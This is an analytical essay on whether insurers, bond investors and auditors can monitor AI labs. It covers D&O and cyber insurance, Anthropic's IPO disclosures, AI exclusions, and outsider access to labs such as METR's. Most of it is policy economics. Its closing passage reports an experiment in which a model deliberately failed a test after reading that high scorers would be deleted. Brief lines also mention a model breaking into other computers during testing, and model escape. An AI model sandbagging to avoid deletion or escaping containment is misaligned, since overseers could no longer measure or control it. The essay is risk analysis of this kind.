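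Baker and Griffith (2007), in *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance*, asked whether insurers do so. Premiums and policy limits weren't public, so they relied on interviews, described in their companion article, *Predicting Corporate Governance Risk* (2007). Between late 2004 and early 2006 they spoke to 41 people in the business, including 21 underwriters (who decide whom to insure and at what price), six brokers, and four managers who bought insurance for public companies. Leaders of the underwriters' professional society suggested the first interviewees, who then suggested others.

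Interviews like these can explain why insurers behave as they do but can't measure how common the behaviour is, and few of the interviewees were customers. The timing should have favoured monitoring, though, because Enron and WorldCom had collapsed in accounting scandals a few years earlier, reminding insurers what bad management could cost.

Baker and Griffith found that insurers screened companies closely before selling them a policy but did not monitor them afterward. Underwriters asked detailed questions about how a company was run. They cared less about its formal structure than about its "culture" and "character", and they tried to charge riskier companies more. Insurers also did not control what companies spent on lawyers when shareholders sued.

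Even the screening may not have affected prices much. The D&O Diary, a blog about this kind of insurance, reports in a review of Baker and Griffith's later book that risky companies paid only slightly more. *Failed Governance* (2018), an essay on the same book, says the book found that premiums did not vary with risk at all. Underwriters probably tried to charge more for bad management but had little room to do so because of competition.

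An earlier post on The D&O Diary (2006) gives an insider's explanation for the lack of monitoring. Its author, one of Baker and Griffith's interviewees, had run a D&O insurance business founded on the idea that advice on preventing lawsuits would attract customers, but it didn't attract enough of them. Companies wanted to buy insurance with as little effort as possible, and a competitor would always offer similar cover at a similar price without asking for anything. Some of the companies' lawyers saw the advice as competition, or as a trick that would let the insurer refuse a claim later. Good advisers were expensive, and nobody could promise results, since shareholders may sue even a well-run company when its whole industry is in trouble.

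A big enough discount might have persuaded customers. But if a company with billions of dollars in revenue pays $2 million for its cover, a 10% discount would save it only $200,000, and its chief executive won't give up much freedom for that.

Baker and Griffith partly blame the fact that managers choose the policy. It protects the managers, but shareholders pay for it and might prefer an insurer that monitored the managers. A lab would have a similar problem if the executives who wanted to release a model early also chose the insurer. The blogger agrees that insurers don't monitor, but doubts that D&O cover makes managers behave worse, because they also fear prosecution and disgrace. The interviews can't settle that, because they didn't measure misconduct.

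Verstein (2022), in *Changing Guards*, offers another explanation: insurers can ignore bad management because they recover their losses from the same customer in later years. Suppose an insurer pays a $20 million settlement and then raises the company's premium by $4 million a year for six years. It gets back $24 million, so it has in effect made a loan. Like the surety of a rich lab, it mainly needs the customer to stay solvent. Verstein would make companies change insurers regularly, so that an insurer couldn't count on this repayment. A drawback for AI labs is that an insurer might need a year or two to understand how a lab works, and would then have to hand over to one that knew less.

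Trout counts D&O insurance among the failures, and his theory suggests why it was an unpromising case. He expects insurers to do most to reduce accidents that hurt strangers. In D&O cases, the victims are the company's own shareholders, who can sell their shares or vote against the directors, and some of the harm comes from deliberate fraud. The size of the policies fits his theory less well. Policies above about $100 million are supposed to get special attention from insurers, and large companies typically had more D&O cover than that. But several insurers usually share such a large amount, so each has less at stake and would rather leave the checking to another.

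Climate risk may be an exception. Miazad (2024), who interviewed insurance experts, reports that D&O insurers are beginning to monitor how companies handle it. She argues that climate change, unlike ordinary mismanagement, threatens the insurance industry's own finances. Trout would expect insurers to react the same way to AI catastrophes if they had enough money at stake.

### What cyber insurers were supposed to discover

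In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security invited experts to Washington to discuss expanding the market for cyber insurance. It hoped that insurers would do for computer security what they had done for fire safety. *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) describes the reasoning. Insurers would see the claims from many attacks, so they could work out which defences had worked. They would offer discounts to companies that adopted those defences, and they could update the list of defences each year when policies were renewed, far faster than a government could pass a regulation.

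The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to make companies more secure. They expect insurance for AI to disappoint in the same way.

The first difficulty was poor data. State laws required companies to disclose thefts of personal information, so insurers knew something about those and covered them first. Companies mostly had no duty to report other incidents, such as espionage or ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays), and most kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Attackers also changed their methods as defences improved, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones.

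Trout answers that every new risk lacks data, and that insurers have priced some risks well without much of it. By the 1970s, he says, nuclear insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran, while the latest government report put it at 1 in 20,000. The insurers were much closer. He adds that an insurer can attack an AI model to find its weaknesses, which is far cheaper than stress-testing a reactor. This is a fair reply about price, but an insurer that knows an industry's average risk still may not know what to ask a particular customer to fix.

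### Questionnaires and lawyers

Most insurers sent customers questionnaires, though they could have learned more by testing each customer's systems. For example, a company might truthfully answer that it uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. But if the company has forgotten to turn the feature on for some old accounts, an attacker could still get in through one of them.

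In a second article, *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff explain that brokers and customers pressed insurers to keep these assessments light, and an insurer that insisted on a more thorough one risked losing the customer. Most insurers based their premiums on a company's revenue and industry, so a company that improved its security saved little or nothing.

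Insurers would also have struggled to pay for thorough testing. Trout puts typical cyber premiums at 0.05% to 0.5% of the policy limit, so a company with $5 million of cover would pay between $2,500 and $25,000 a year. The insurer has to pay claims out of that premium, and a skilled tester could use up the rest in a few days.

Trout agrees with Shavell that even crude premiums can discourage risky activity, though they would only weakly restrain a lab. A premium based on revenue would rise when the lab sold more, but not when it trained a more dangerous model or started using one internally.

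Insurers also missed chances to learn from past cyberattacks. After an attack, a lawyer often directs the whole response. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) says lawyers have this role partly because they can supposedly keep the findings confidential. In some cases, according to Trout, lawyers supplied by the insurer stop outside investigators from sharing their findings even with the company that was attacked. Anyone who sued the company could use those findings as evidence of negligence. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) draws on 69 expert interviews to study how lawyers and insurers influence the technical staff who respond to attacks.

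An insurer's claims records may therefore not show which defences the customer had. Insurers kept requiring encryption, firewalls and similar controls but, according to Schwarcz and Wolff, often lacked good evidence about which worked best. The Homeland Security plan depended on that evidence.

Trout's remedy is to combine strict liability with reporting requirements, so that hiding evidence gains the company less. He cites workplace injuries, for which American states made employers responsible in the 1910s. Insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into workplaces, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Machines and working conditions also changed a great deal in those years, so insurers probably deserve only part of the credit.

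Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government collect the data and set the rules itself. Congress did not pass a general law on reporting cyber incidents in critical infrastructure until 2022, ten years after the Homeland Security meeting, and Schwarcz and Wolff don't want to wait as long with AI. They and Trout both welcome California's 2025 law requiring large AI companies to report on their safeguards.

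### After the ransomware losses

Ransomware claims surged unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, and insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. According to Trout, cyber insurers now also agree on requiring certain controls, including multi-factor authentication and endpoint detection (software that watches individual computers for signs of an attack). They no longer rely only on an annual form, and scan customers' systems continuously for weaknesses with help from the large cloud companies. Schwarcz and Wolff, writing three months before Trout, said that many insurers still depended on questionnaires, so the change may be uneven.

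These requirements partly answer the objection about prices, because an insurer can refuse to cover customers who lack a control even if it can't work out how much safer the control would make them. Trout suggests that insurers could similarly require AI companies to protect their models against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model reads.

It is harder to say whether insured companies are now safer, though the insurers are doing well. Trout reports that their losses came to 32.4% of premiums in 2017, even though that year's NotPetya attack cost them about $3 billion. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021, then returned to its earlier level. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic, but ransomware claims began to surge in 2019, so the pandemic can't be the whole explanation.

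An insurer's ratio can improve without its customers becoming more secure. If an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $90 million in claims, its ratio is 90%. If it doubles its premiums and claims stay the same, the ratio falls to 45%. The median annual loss from cyber incidents has grown about fifteenfold in 15 years, according to the Geneva Association (2026), an insurance industry body. That growth doesn't show whether insurance works either, because companies have come to depend more on computers and attackers have become more capable.

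None of these figures compares insured companies with similar uninsured ones. Even that comparison could mislead, because companies that expect an attack are keener to buy cover and insurers turn away companies with the worst defences. The new requirements might allow a better test, because policies come up for renewal in different months. When an insurer first demanded multi-factor authentication, some customers had to adopt it almost a year before others. Researchers with access to the insurer's records could compare break-ins in the two groups, much as Boomhower compared Texas drillers.

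*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that insurers' demands determined companies' security practices while Congress was still debating. It also says that the market took about 20 years to mature and never developed a way to verify customers' defences. Both could be true if insurers spread a checklist of standard precautions but couldn't tell how well customers carried them out.

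### Is it only damage control?

In a 2022 article, Daniel Schwarcz and another law professor, Kenneth Abraham, had already made a broader case against relying on insurers. They were answering optimists such as Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, who argue in a Cato Institute article that government regulators generally have no better information than anyone else and aren't paid for good results.

Abraham and Schwarcz reply that most of what insurers do only limits the carelessness that insurance encourages. They call this damage control. The insured lab in the earlier example fits this description, since its inspectors undid only half of the extra risk.

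They say the same of deductibles, which people often cite as a way for insurers to keep customers careful. A deductible leaves part of the loss uninsured, so in their view the insurer has added nothing. Trout concedes that they have a point, but says even a small deductible can change behaviour more than its size would suggest.

To make customers safer than they would be without insurance, an insurer has to spend money that it may not get back. A rival may undercut it, or the customer may decide that it is now safe enough to go without cover. Insurers also need their customers to face losses. If a new safety standard halved an industry's claims, competition would eventually cut its insurers' premium income by about half too. Trout replies that a legal duty to buy cover would stop customers from dropping it, and that insurers can profit while losses are falling if the fall is predictable.

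The Michigan fuel tank study doesn't settle this argument, because it included no uninsured owners for comparison. But Abraham and Schwarcz's objection is somewhat weaker for the largest AI disasters. A $500 million policy gives a lab little extra reason to be careless if a $100 billion disaster would bankrupt it anyway. Because the insurer has less added carelessness to offset, a modest amount of monitoring could be enough to leave the lab safer than it was without cover. Trout adds that even the sceptics accept that specialised insurers can reduce losses.

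### A lab as the customer

AI labs share most of the features that made cyber insurance hard to do well. Their systems are complicated and change quickly, one flaw can affect many companies at once, labs can keep many incidents to themselves, and experts haven't agreed on which safeguards work.

Cyber insurers also have to deal with criminals, a problem that a lab's insurer would only partly share. An attacker who knows that a company has ransomware cover may demand more money, and a company that improves its defences may only divert the attacker to another company. Kidnap insurers face a similar danger, but Trout cites research suggesting that they have limited it, largely because there are so few of them. A lab's insurer would face clever opponents if it covered the misuse of a model by hackers or terrorists, but if it covered accidents during the lab's own testing, most claims would come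 from the lab's mistakes, which an inspector has a better chance of correcting.

Premiums would also be much higher. Trout suggests that a few insurers might cover AI catastrophes up to a few hundred million dollars, for a yearly premium of about 6% to 10% of the limit. A $300 million policy would then bring in $18 million to $30 million a year, compared with $150,000 to $1.5 million at typical cyber prices. If the lab had a 2% yearly chance of using up the whole policy, the insurer's expected loss would be $6 million a year. That would leave at least $12 million for overheads, profit and the cost of the capital backing the policy, and the insurer could spend a few million of it on engineers. There is some sign of this in cyber insurance, where Trout says the few large insurers that sell big policies have invested in detailed modelling and in services to prevent losses.

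The problem with D&O insurance is harder to avoid. An insurer could hire excellent engineers and still lose a lab's business, either because a competitor only sent a questionnaire or because the lab decided to carry the risk itself.

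## Observation: who insures AI labs in 2026

AI labs already carry most of their own risk. They seldom disclose their insurance, but Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on October 26, 2026, which required it to tell potential buyers what might cause them to lose money.

### What Anthropic told investors

Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, quotes Anthropic's warning that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026), Anthropic added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or the expertise to cover the harm. A lack of expertise is the bigger problem for anyone who wants insurers to monitor labs, because more capital could fix a lack of capacity,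 but an insurer that can't judge a risk can't tell the lab what to fix.

The warning about insurance is weak evidence on its own. Companies that sell shares have good reason to warn about everything, since a warning makes it harder for investors to sue later. Anthropic's warnings fill more than 90 pages, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*, and they include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

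A copyright case gives firmer evidence. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate sites. Insurance did not cover the full settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). CSIS says the money came from Anthropic's balance sheet, but Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) had said that only some of it would, so insurers may have paid part. The claim arose from how Anthropic gathered material to train its models rather than from customers' use of them. An inspector could probably have spotted the problem, because Anthropic kept the pirated copies in its own library.

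Sellers also lists uncapped indemnities among Anthropic's disclosures. An indemnity is a promise to pay for someone else's loss, such as the damages a customer owes if a model's output infringes a copyright. A lab that gives an uncapped indemnity is acting as an insurer with no limit on what it may owe. If 1,000 customers each faced a $2 million claim, the lab would owe $2 billion, while its own insurers would stop paying at their policy limits. For many other losses, the lab's liability is limited. CSIS points out that AI suppliers cap their liability, which leaves the rest to the businesses that use their models, and in the end to consumers.

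Anthropic also reported rising costs for D&O insurance. Its insurers will have more reason to ask how the company is run once public shareholders can sue over a fall in the share price. But if they behave like the insurers Baker and Griffith studied, they will stop asking after they sell the policy.

### OpenAI's $300 million

The only public figure for OpenAI's cover is older and less certain. In October 2025 Semafor, summarising a Financial Times report, put the company's cover for new AI risks at up to $300 million, although accounts of the amount differed. Aon, which arranged the cover, is a broker, though Semafor calls it an insurer, so the money at risk belongs to other companies. CSIS still gave a figure of roughly $300 million in 2026.

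Even if the high figure is right, the insurance would have covered only a fifth of Anthropic's copyright settlement, and it equaled only 0.5% of the $60 billion that OpenAI had raised from investors by then. According to the same report, both labs were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits that their insurance would not cover.

Several insurers normally share a policy of this size, so each one, like a small bondholder, has little reason to pay for monitoring. They often let one insurer set the terms, which spares the customer from answering several sets of questions but doesn't increase the amount the lead insurer could lose.

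### Shareholders with money but few votes

Most of the outside money behind Anthropic belongs to its shareholders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it. If an accident cost Anthropic $10 billion, its shareholders would bear nearly all of the loss, even with as much insurance as OpenAI reportedly has.

Victims might not be able to collect all of the $131 billion, though. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. If an accident drove away customers, the company would still owe its suppliers, and victims might have to share the remaining money with them. A lab can therefore become judgment-proof even when the harm it causes is smaller than its bank balance.

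Public shareholders would have little power to make Anthropic more careful. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, held by a company that the seven co-founders control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees who are supposed to have no financial interest in Anthropic, elects a majority of the board. The public would buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. If buyers in the offering ended up with a tenth of the ordinary voting shares, they would have about 5% of the vote. They could use it only to fill the minority of board seats that the trust doesn't fill and to vote on other general business. According to Law360, Anthropic warns that shareholders may find it hard to replace directors and managers.

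Proposals for risk-bearers try to give influence to people who would lose money in a disaster. Anthropic's structure instead gives control of most of the board to trustees who have nothing to gain from a rushed release. That could work just as well, but Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not a safety body. He also says the founders and employees together can overrule it.

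Giving public shareholders more votes might not help safety. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic told investors that it may delay or cancel a release if a model needs more testing, and that this could hurt its competitive position. Shareholders who cared mainly about growth would vote against such a delay.

### Insurers write AI out of ordinary policies

Some insurers carry AI risk without having decided to. According to CSIS, most companies' ordinary liability policies date from before generative AI became common, and insurers generally accept that these policies cover it. These insurers have money at stake but set their premiums without asking about AI.

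Many insurers now want to drop this exposure. The Information reported in April 2026 that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from subsidiaries of large insurers to exclude damage related to AI. CSIS counts more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions in 2026. Insurers don't have to use an approved exclusion, so some may keep covering AI for customers they trust. How much cover a lab would lose depends on the exclusion's wording. The insurer W.R. Berkley drafted one for any claim based on the use, deployment or development of AI, which would leave a lab with almost no cover.

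CSIS explains the retreat with a nine-part test of whether a risk is insurable. A Geneva Association assessment found that generative AI failed three parts outright: the size of the largest possible loss, the frequency of losses, and how much the insurer can see of the risk. An insurer often can't tell which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether its safeguards exist. CSIS considers this lack of visibility the most basic problem, because the others become easier to solve once insurers can see what they are covering.

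CSIS also argues that insurance has become the most important regulator of AI use in America, since many businesses treat an uninsurable activity as a forbidden one. It cites the American and European sanctions that cut off liability insurance in 2012 for tankers carrying Iranian oil, after which most of the world's tankers stopped carrying it. The sanctions worked because nearly every major oil port turns away uninsured ships. AI labs face no similar barrier to operating uninsured. Exclusions might make a hospital or a bank hesitate to buy an AI product, which would cost the lab some sales, but the lab could keep training models and using them internally.

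### Cover for AI products, and the tests that come with it

A small specialist market has appeared alongside the exclusions. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines. CSIS also names the large reinsurer Munich Re and three newer companies: Armilla, Testudo and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). CSIS says specialist cover is limited to a maximum of $25 million to $50 million per customer.

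These insurers examine what they cover more closely than most cyber insurers did at first. Beazley's underwriters ask structured questions about how a customer manages AI, and make the answers a condition of cover. Munich Re insures the performance of an AI tool that screens mortgage applications, and evaluated the tool itself. Armilla also assesses a model before covering it, and its policy can pay if the model later performs much worse than in the assessment. AIUC has written a standard for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks for a user. Its testers try to make an agent leak private data, give harmful answers or make things up.

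Insurance against poor performance suits a product that makes the same kind of decision over and over. Suppose a lender's tool wrongly approves 2% of applications, and an insurer promises to pay if the rate goes above 4%. The insurer can run the tool on thousands of old applications with known outcomes and base its price on the results. It can repeat the test whenever the lender updates the tool.

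Around 2024, two would-be founders, Flo and Rudolf, spent a month exploring a start-up idea for insuring AI products, beginning with tools that do legal work, whose mistakes are harder to count. They planned to have people compare an AI lawyer's work with that of human lawyers. If the AI made mistakes no more often, they would assume it was no more likely to cause a malpractice claim and base its premium on human lawyers' claims history. They would then not have to estimate legal losses from scratch, which would be very hard because the size of a loss depends much more on the case than on the AI.

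Neither method would work well for a lab's most dangerous activities. An insurer can't measure how often a catastrophe happens by running thousands of trials, and claims histories from human professions don't cover risks such as a model escaping from its test environment.

Nearly all of this cover is for firms that build or use AI products. A specialist policy might pay if a retailer's chatbot promises refunds that the retailer doesn't owe. The retailer's policy wouldn't cover the damage if a lab's model broke into other companies' computers during a test, as in the $300 million case. Those victims can claim from the lab or from their own cyber insurers. The retailer's insurer wants to know how often the chatbot misleads customers, but has no reason to ask how the lab contains a new model during training or what the lab's staff use it for before release. Specialist insurers might still put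 some indirect pressure on labs, because firms that fail the insurers' tests may look for a more reliable model.

The company that does the testing may also have little to lose. Flo and Rudolf explain that insurance start-ups commonly begin as managing general agents, which set the price and often sell the policy while a reinsurer provides the money. Armilla's cover started in 2025 with backing from insurers at Lloyd's of London. An agent has a reason to test honestly, since it will lose its backer if claims are too high. But an agent that earns a commission on each sale also has a reason to pass a doubtful customer, and the rare catastrophe that would expose its mistake might not happen for decades.

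### Why a rich lab may not want an outside insurer

Flo and Rudolf spoke to 15 people in the insurance industry and interviewed 20 potential customers. They decided that labs were poor potential customers because labs are mostly too big to need outside insurance and know far more about their own risk than an insurer does. Neither founder had a background in insurance, and most of their conversations were with firms that build AI products, so their conclusion about labs is an informed guess, though the economics mostly support it.

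Suppose a company with wealth W has a yearly chance p of losing an amount L, and is moderately cautious, in the sense that each doubling of its wealth is worth the same to it. The most it would pay each year for full insurance is

W × [1 − (1 − L/W)^p]

For a 2% chance of losing $300 million, the formula gives these results:

| Company's wealth | Most it would pay each year |
|---|---|
| $310m | $20.6m |
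| $400m | $10.9m |
| $1bn | $7.1m |
| $131bn | $6.01m |

The average loss is $6 million a year in every case. A company with as much money as Anthropic would pay less than $10,000 on top of that for insurance, because losing $300 million would hardly affect it. Only the first company might accept the premium of $18 million to $30 million that Trout's estimate implies. A company much poorer than the first has Shavell's reason not to buy insurance, since part of the premium would go towards damages it could never have paid.

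Real companies also buy insurance because a contract requires it or because they want the insurer's lawyers, so the formula understates demand. At least one of the firms that Flo and Rudolf interviewed wanted cover mainly as a contractual formality. Large customers could require labs to carry insurance, as ports require of oil tankers, but they would probably ask for cover against their own losses and not against harm to strangers.

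A deal is also harder to reach because a lab knows more about its own risk than the insurer does. In the earlier example, an insurer that can't tell safe labs from dangerous ones charges them all $10 million a year for $500 million of cover. A lab that knows it is safe expects to get back only $5 million a year in claims, so it may well decline. If all the safe labs decline, the insurer is left with the dangerous ones and has to charge $15 million a year.

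Supporters of insurance hope that safe labs will let insurers inspect them because they could get a better price, but a lab with little need for cover has little reason to accept an inspection. The lab's advantage over the insurer in knowing its own risk is also smaller for catastrophes than for everyday failures. Its managers know which safety tests they skipped, but they don't know the true chance of a disaster, and if Trout is right about overconfident founders, many will underestimate it.

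Insurers have their own reasons to hold back. Flo and Rudolf found no reinsurer willing to back them, and learned that a new company normally needs 6 to 24 months to get one. They also found that insurers often pay attention to a new risk only after it has caused a big loss. The two founders considered asking the labs to supply the capital for insuring AI products, but gave up as the legal structure grew more complicated.

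A lab can get some of the benefits of insurance without an outside insurer by paying premiums to a captive, an insurance company it owns, which builds up reserves and pays any claims. Naik's *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* (2026) reports that captives are already growing quickly on the physical side of the industry. International Business Times' *AI Data Centers Are Too Big to Insure* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies may start to bypass traditional insurers altogether. Catastrophe bonds may also come to cover data centres. These arrangements cover damage to data centres, not harm done by a model, but the financial reasoning is much the same for liability, so some proposals for compulsory insurance would forbid captives.

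A lab's captive can still bring in an outside monitor by buying reinsurance. Suppose the captive pays the first $1 billion of any claim and reinsurers pay the next $500 million. The lab would still have a strong reason to prevent ordinary accidents, while the reinsurers, who would lose money only in a very large accident, would concentrate on the failures that could cause one. The lab would have to want the reinsurance, though, and Anthropic has enough money on hand to pay the full $1.5 billion more than 80 times.

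## What an outsider can see inside an AI lab

A lab that wanted insurance would have to let the insurer look inside. To judge the chance of a disaster, an insurer or investor bearing the risk would want the lab's safety test results, a list of its unreleased models, details of its security and how staff use AI internally, the incident log, and frank conversations with employees. In 2026 the public gets a little of this and a few evaluators get much more, but there is no public sign that any insurer or investor has as much access as those evaluators.

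### What labs publish

Labs describe each new model's abilities, behaviour in tests and safeguards in a system card. The lab chooses the tests, and each card is about one model, whereas an insurer would cover the whole company. Brundage and colleagues found that cards often leave out how the lab ran its tests. Some cards mention outside evaluators without naming them, so an insurer wouldn't know whom to contact with questions.

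State laws fill some of the gaps. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest labs to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of how they assessed its catastrophic risks. A lab must also report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, and regularly send that office a summary of the risks from its internal use of models. California's public records law doesn't cover these reports, so an insurer can't use it to get them. New York's RAISE Act gives labs only 72 hours to report an incident, and Illinois has a disclosure law too. Brundage and colleagues judge that the California and New York laws fully cover information security, but only some of the risks from misuse and from models that behave in unintended ways.

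California's definition of a critical incident is also narrow. In most cases, an incident counts only if it involves a death, an injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An insurer would most like to hear about smaller failures, as nuclear insurers do, but a lab could have a dozen in a year without having to report any to the state.

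Outsiders can also consult the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a scorecard from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Its survey asked labs 16 questions about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release and only three about internal use of models. Anthropic received the highest overall grade. The index makes labs easier to compare, but the survey answers come from the labs themselves. A score that sets a bond's price, such as Reti and Weil's Catastrophic Risk Index, would need better evidence.

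### What a few evaluators see

At the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could do little more than query a model, but a few have since gained much deeper access. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot by METR, a non-profit that evaluates the most capable models. In the pilot, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. The companies also told METR how their staff used and monitored AI.

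In October Anthropic went further, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team would get "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

This access has produced the kind of second opinion that a risk-bearer would pay for. Anthropic publishes risk reports on its models with some passages redacted. For one review, METR read five of the redacted passages and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In the original version of that review, in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a weak survey. In November, METR agreed that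 the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought that the models might already have crossed the lab's early-warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. Insurers and other members of the public can therefore read METR's conclusions but have to trust METR about much of the evidence behind them.

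The table compares what the public and selected evaluators can see. The last column lists what no outsider has, as far as the public record shows.

| What a risk-bearer would want | The public | Selected evaluators | No outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test results | System cards, redacted risk reports | Unredacted reports, their own tests | Proof that the lab has left nothing out |
| Unreleased models | Occasional mentions | The most capable internal models | An independently checked list of every model and training run |
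| Internal use of AI | Brief descriptions, survey answers | How staff use and monitor models | Continuous independent monitoring |
| Security | Policies, breaches that labs disclose | Some controls, though most evaluators study models | Assurance that a skilled spy could not get in |
| Incidents | What the lab or the law makes public | Transcripts, for particular investigations | A live feed of every failure |
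| Staff | Public statements, whistleblowing policies | Interviews | Unannounced interviews with anyone |

Insurers might not qualify for the kind of access METR has. Anthropic wants its evaluators to own none of its shares and not to depend on it financially. An insurer that collected $20 million a year from a lab would depend on it to some extent. The insurer could rely on METR's findings instead, but would need the lab's permission to read them unredacted.

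### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that people who rely on an audit know how much the auditors checked.

| Level | What the auditors do | Rough cost | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test one system for a few weeks and read some internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Practices that differ from the documents, undisclosed models |
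| 2 | Spend months repeating some of the lab's tests, reading records of decisions and interviewing staff | $1m or more | Problems outside the sample, long-running concealment |
| 3 | Examine anything in the company for several years, with continuous monitoring | Several million a year | Very sophisticated deception |
| 4 | Check hardware and records on the assumption that the lab may cheat | Several million a year | Methods of cheating that nobody has thought of |

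They say their cost estimates are very uncertain. In January 2026 they counted one of METR's reviews of Anthropic among the first level 1 audits. They thought level 2 would be possible by mid-2026, and levels 3 and 4 perhaps in 2027, with heavy investment. METR's work inside Anthropic probably already goes beyond level 1.

A level 2 audit costs about $1 million, the same as the monitor in the earlier examples, which was worth buying only if the risk-bearer had more than $200 million at stake. A level 3 audit costs $3 million a year, so if it reduced the risk by the same amount, the threshold would be $600 million, twice the cover that OpenAI reportedly had. A fund with $6 million in a lab's bonds would not buy even the cheapest audit.

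Several risk-bearers could share one audit, but they would need a contract that gave them the full report. Brundage and colleagues propose sending unredacted reports to the lab's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while other outsiders might get only a summary.

An audit can also assess a model correctly but miss risks elsewhere in the company. Auditors might find that a lab's public chatbot is well protected without learning that staff use a more powerful model with fewer safeguards. The lab might loosen a filter the week after the auditors leave. Thieves might copy the model from a poorly guarded research server, even if the product itself is secure. Level 1 audits can miss all of these problems, and a policy covering the lab's liability might have to pay for harm from any of them.

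### Why labs hold information back

Labs have commercial reasons for secrecy. Moreira Tomei and colleagues want standard disclosures that insurers and investors could compare, including how labs divide their computing power, but Anthropic gives computing power as an example of information too sensitive to publish. An insurer that covered several rival labs would learn secrets from each, and each lab would worry that the insurer might accidentally reveal its secrets.

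Secrecy also protects the public. A detailed account of a lab's weaknesses would help anyone trying to steal or misuse its models, and at least two labs have already had AI research stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues. Each outsider with access is another target for thieves. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others probed its systems for a way in. METR (2026) believes that they got no sensitive information, but treated both episodes as near misses. A large insurance policy could involve a broker, several insurers and their reinsurers, any of which might be less careful than METR.

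Other industries handle this problem with "clean rooms", where a few approved people can study documents without taking copies away. An insurer's engineer could work the same way on a computer supplied by the lab, then tell her employer only whether the lab had met the conditions of its insurance policy.

Bond investors have a further difficulty, because funds can sell catastrophe bonds to one another and American securities law generally forbids trading on important information received in confidence. If a lab shows a fund its incident log and the fund discovers that a safeguard has failed, the fund can't sell its bonds or bet against the lab's shares until the news is public. Many funds would therefore rather not see the log. Once a lab's shares trade publicly, the law also restricts the lab from giving important news to selected investors unless they agree to keep it confidential.

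Insurance policies aren't traded, so an insurer can sign a confidentiality agreement and still use what it learns to set the premium or refuse a renewal. It only has to keep the information from the staff who manage its investments. A bond could provide some of the same benefit if its terms funded an independent monitor to read the log and publish a rating. Investors could then trade on the rating, but they would have to trust the monitor.

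A lab's lawyers would also want to control who sees anything that could help a victim in court, such as a memo recommending a fix the lab never made. Lawyers who manage the response to cyberattacks already do this. Showing a confidential legal document to an outsider can end its protection in court, and American courts disagree about when a company can safely share one with its insurer. Sharing one with bond investors would be riskier. A surety might even use the document against the lab if it later sued for repayment.

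Under insurance law, if a lab hides an important fact when it applies for a policy, the insurer may be able to cancel the policy and refuse to pay claims. This gives the lab a strong reason to answer the insurer's questions truthfully, but less reason to investigate problems that the insurer hasn't asked about.

Even a complete and honest disclosure soon goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Trout and colleagues report that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles about every four months. At that pace, it would grow eightfold during a one-year insurance policy and about 500-fold during a three-year bond. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining things that change slowly, such as management, once or twice a year, reviewing each major release or incident as it happens, and monitoring everyday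 changes with software. An insurer could write these checks into its policy.

### Seeing without understanding

Even with full access, a risk-bearer might not understand the danger, because models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* describes a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research in which a model took a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that high scorers would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers and then deliberately failed the test.

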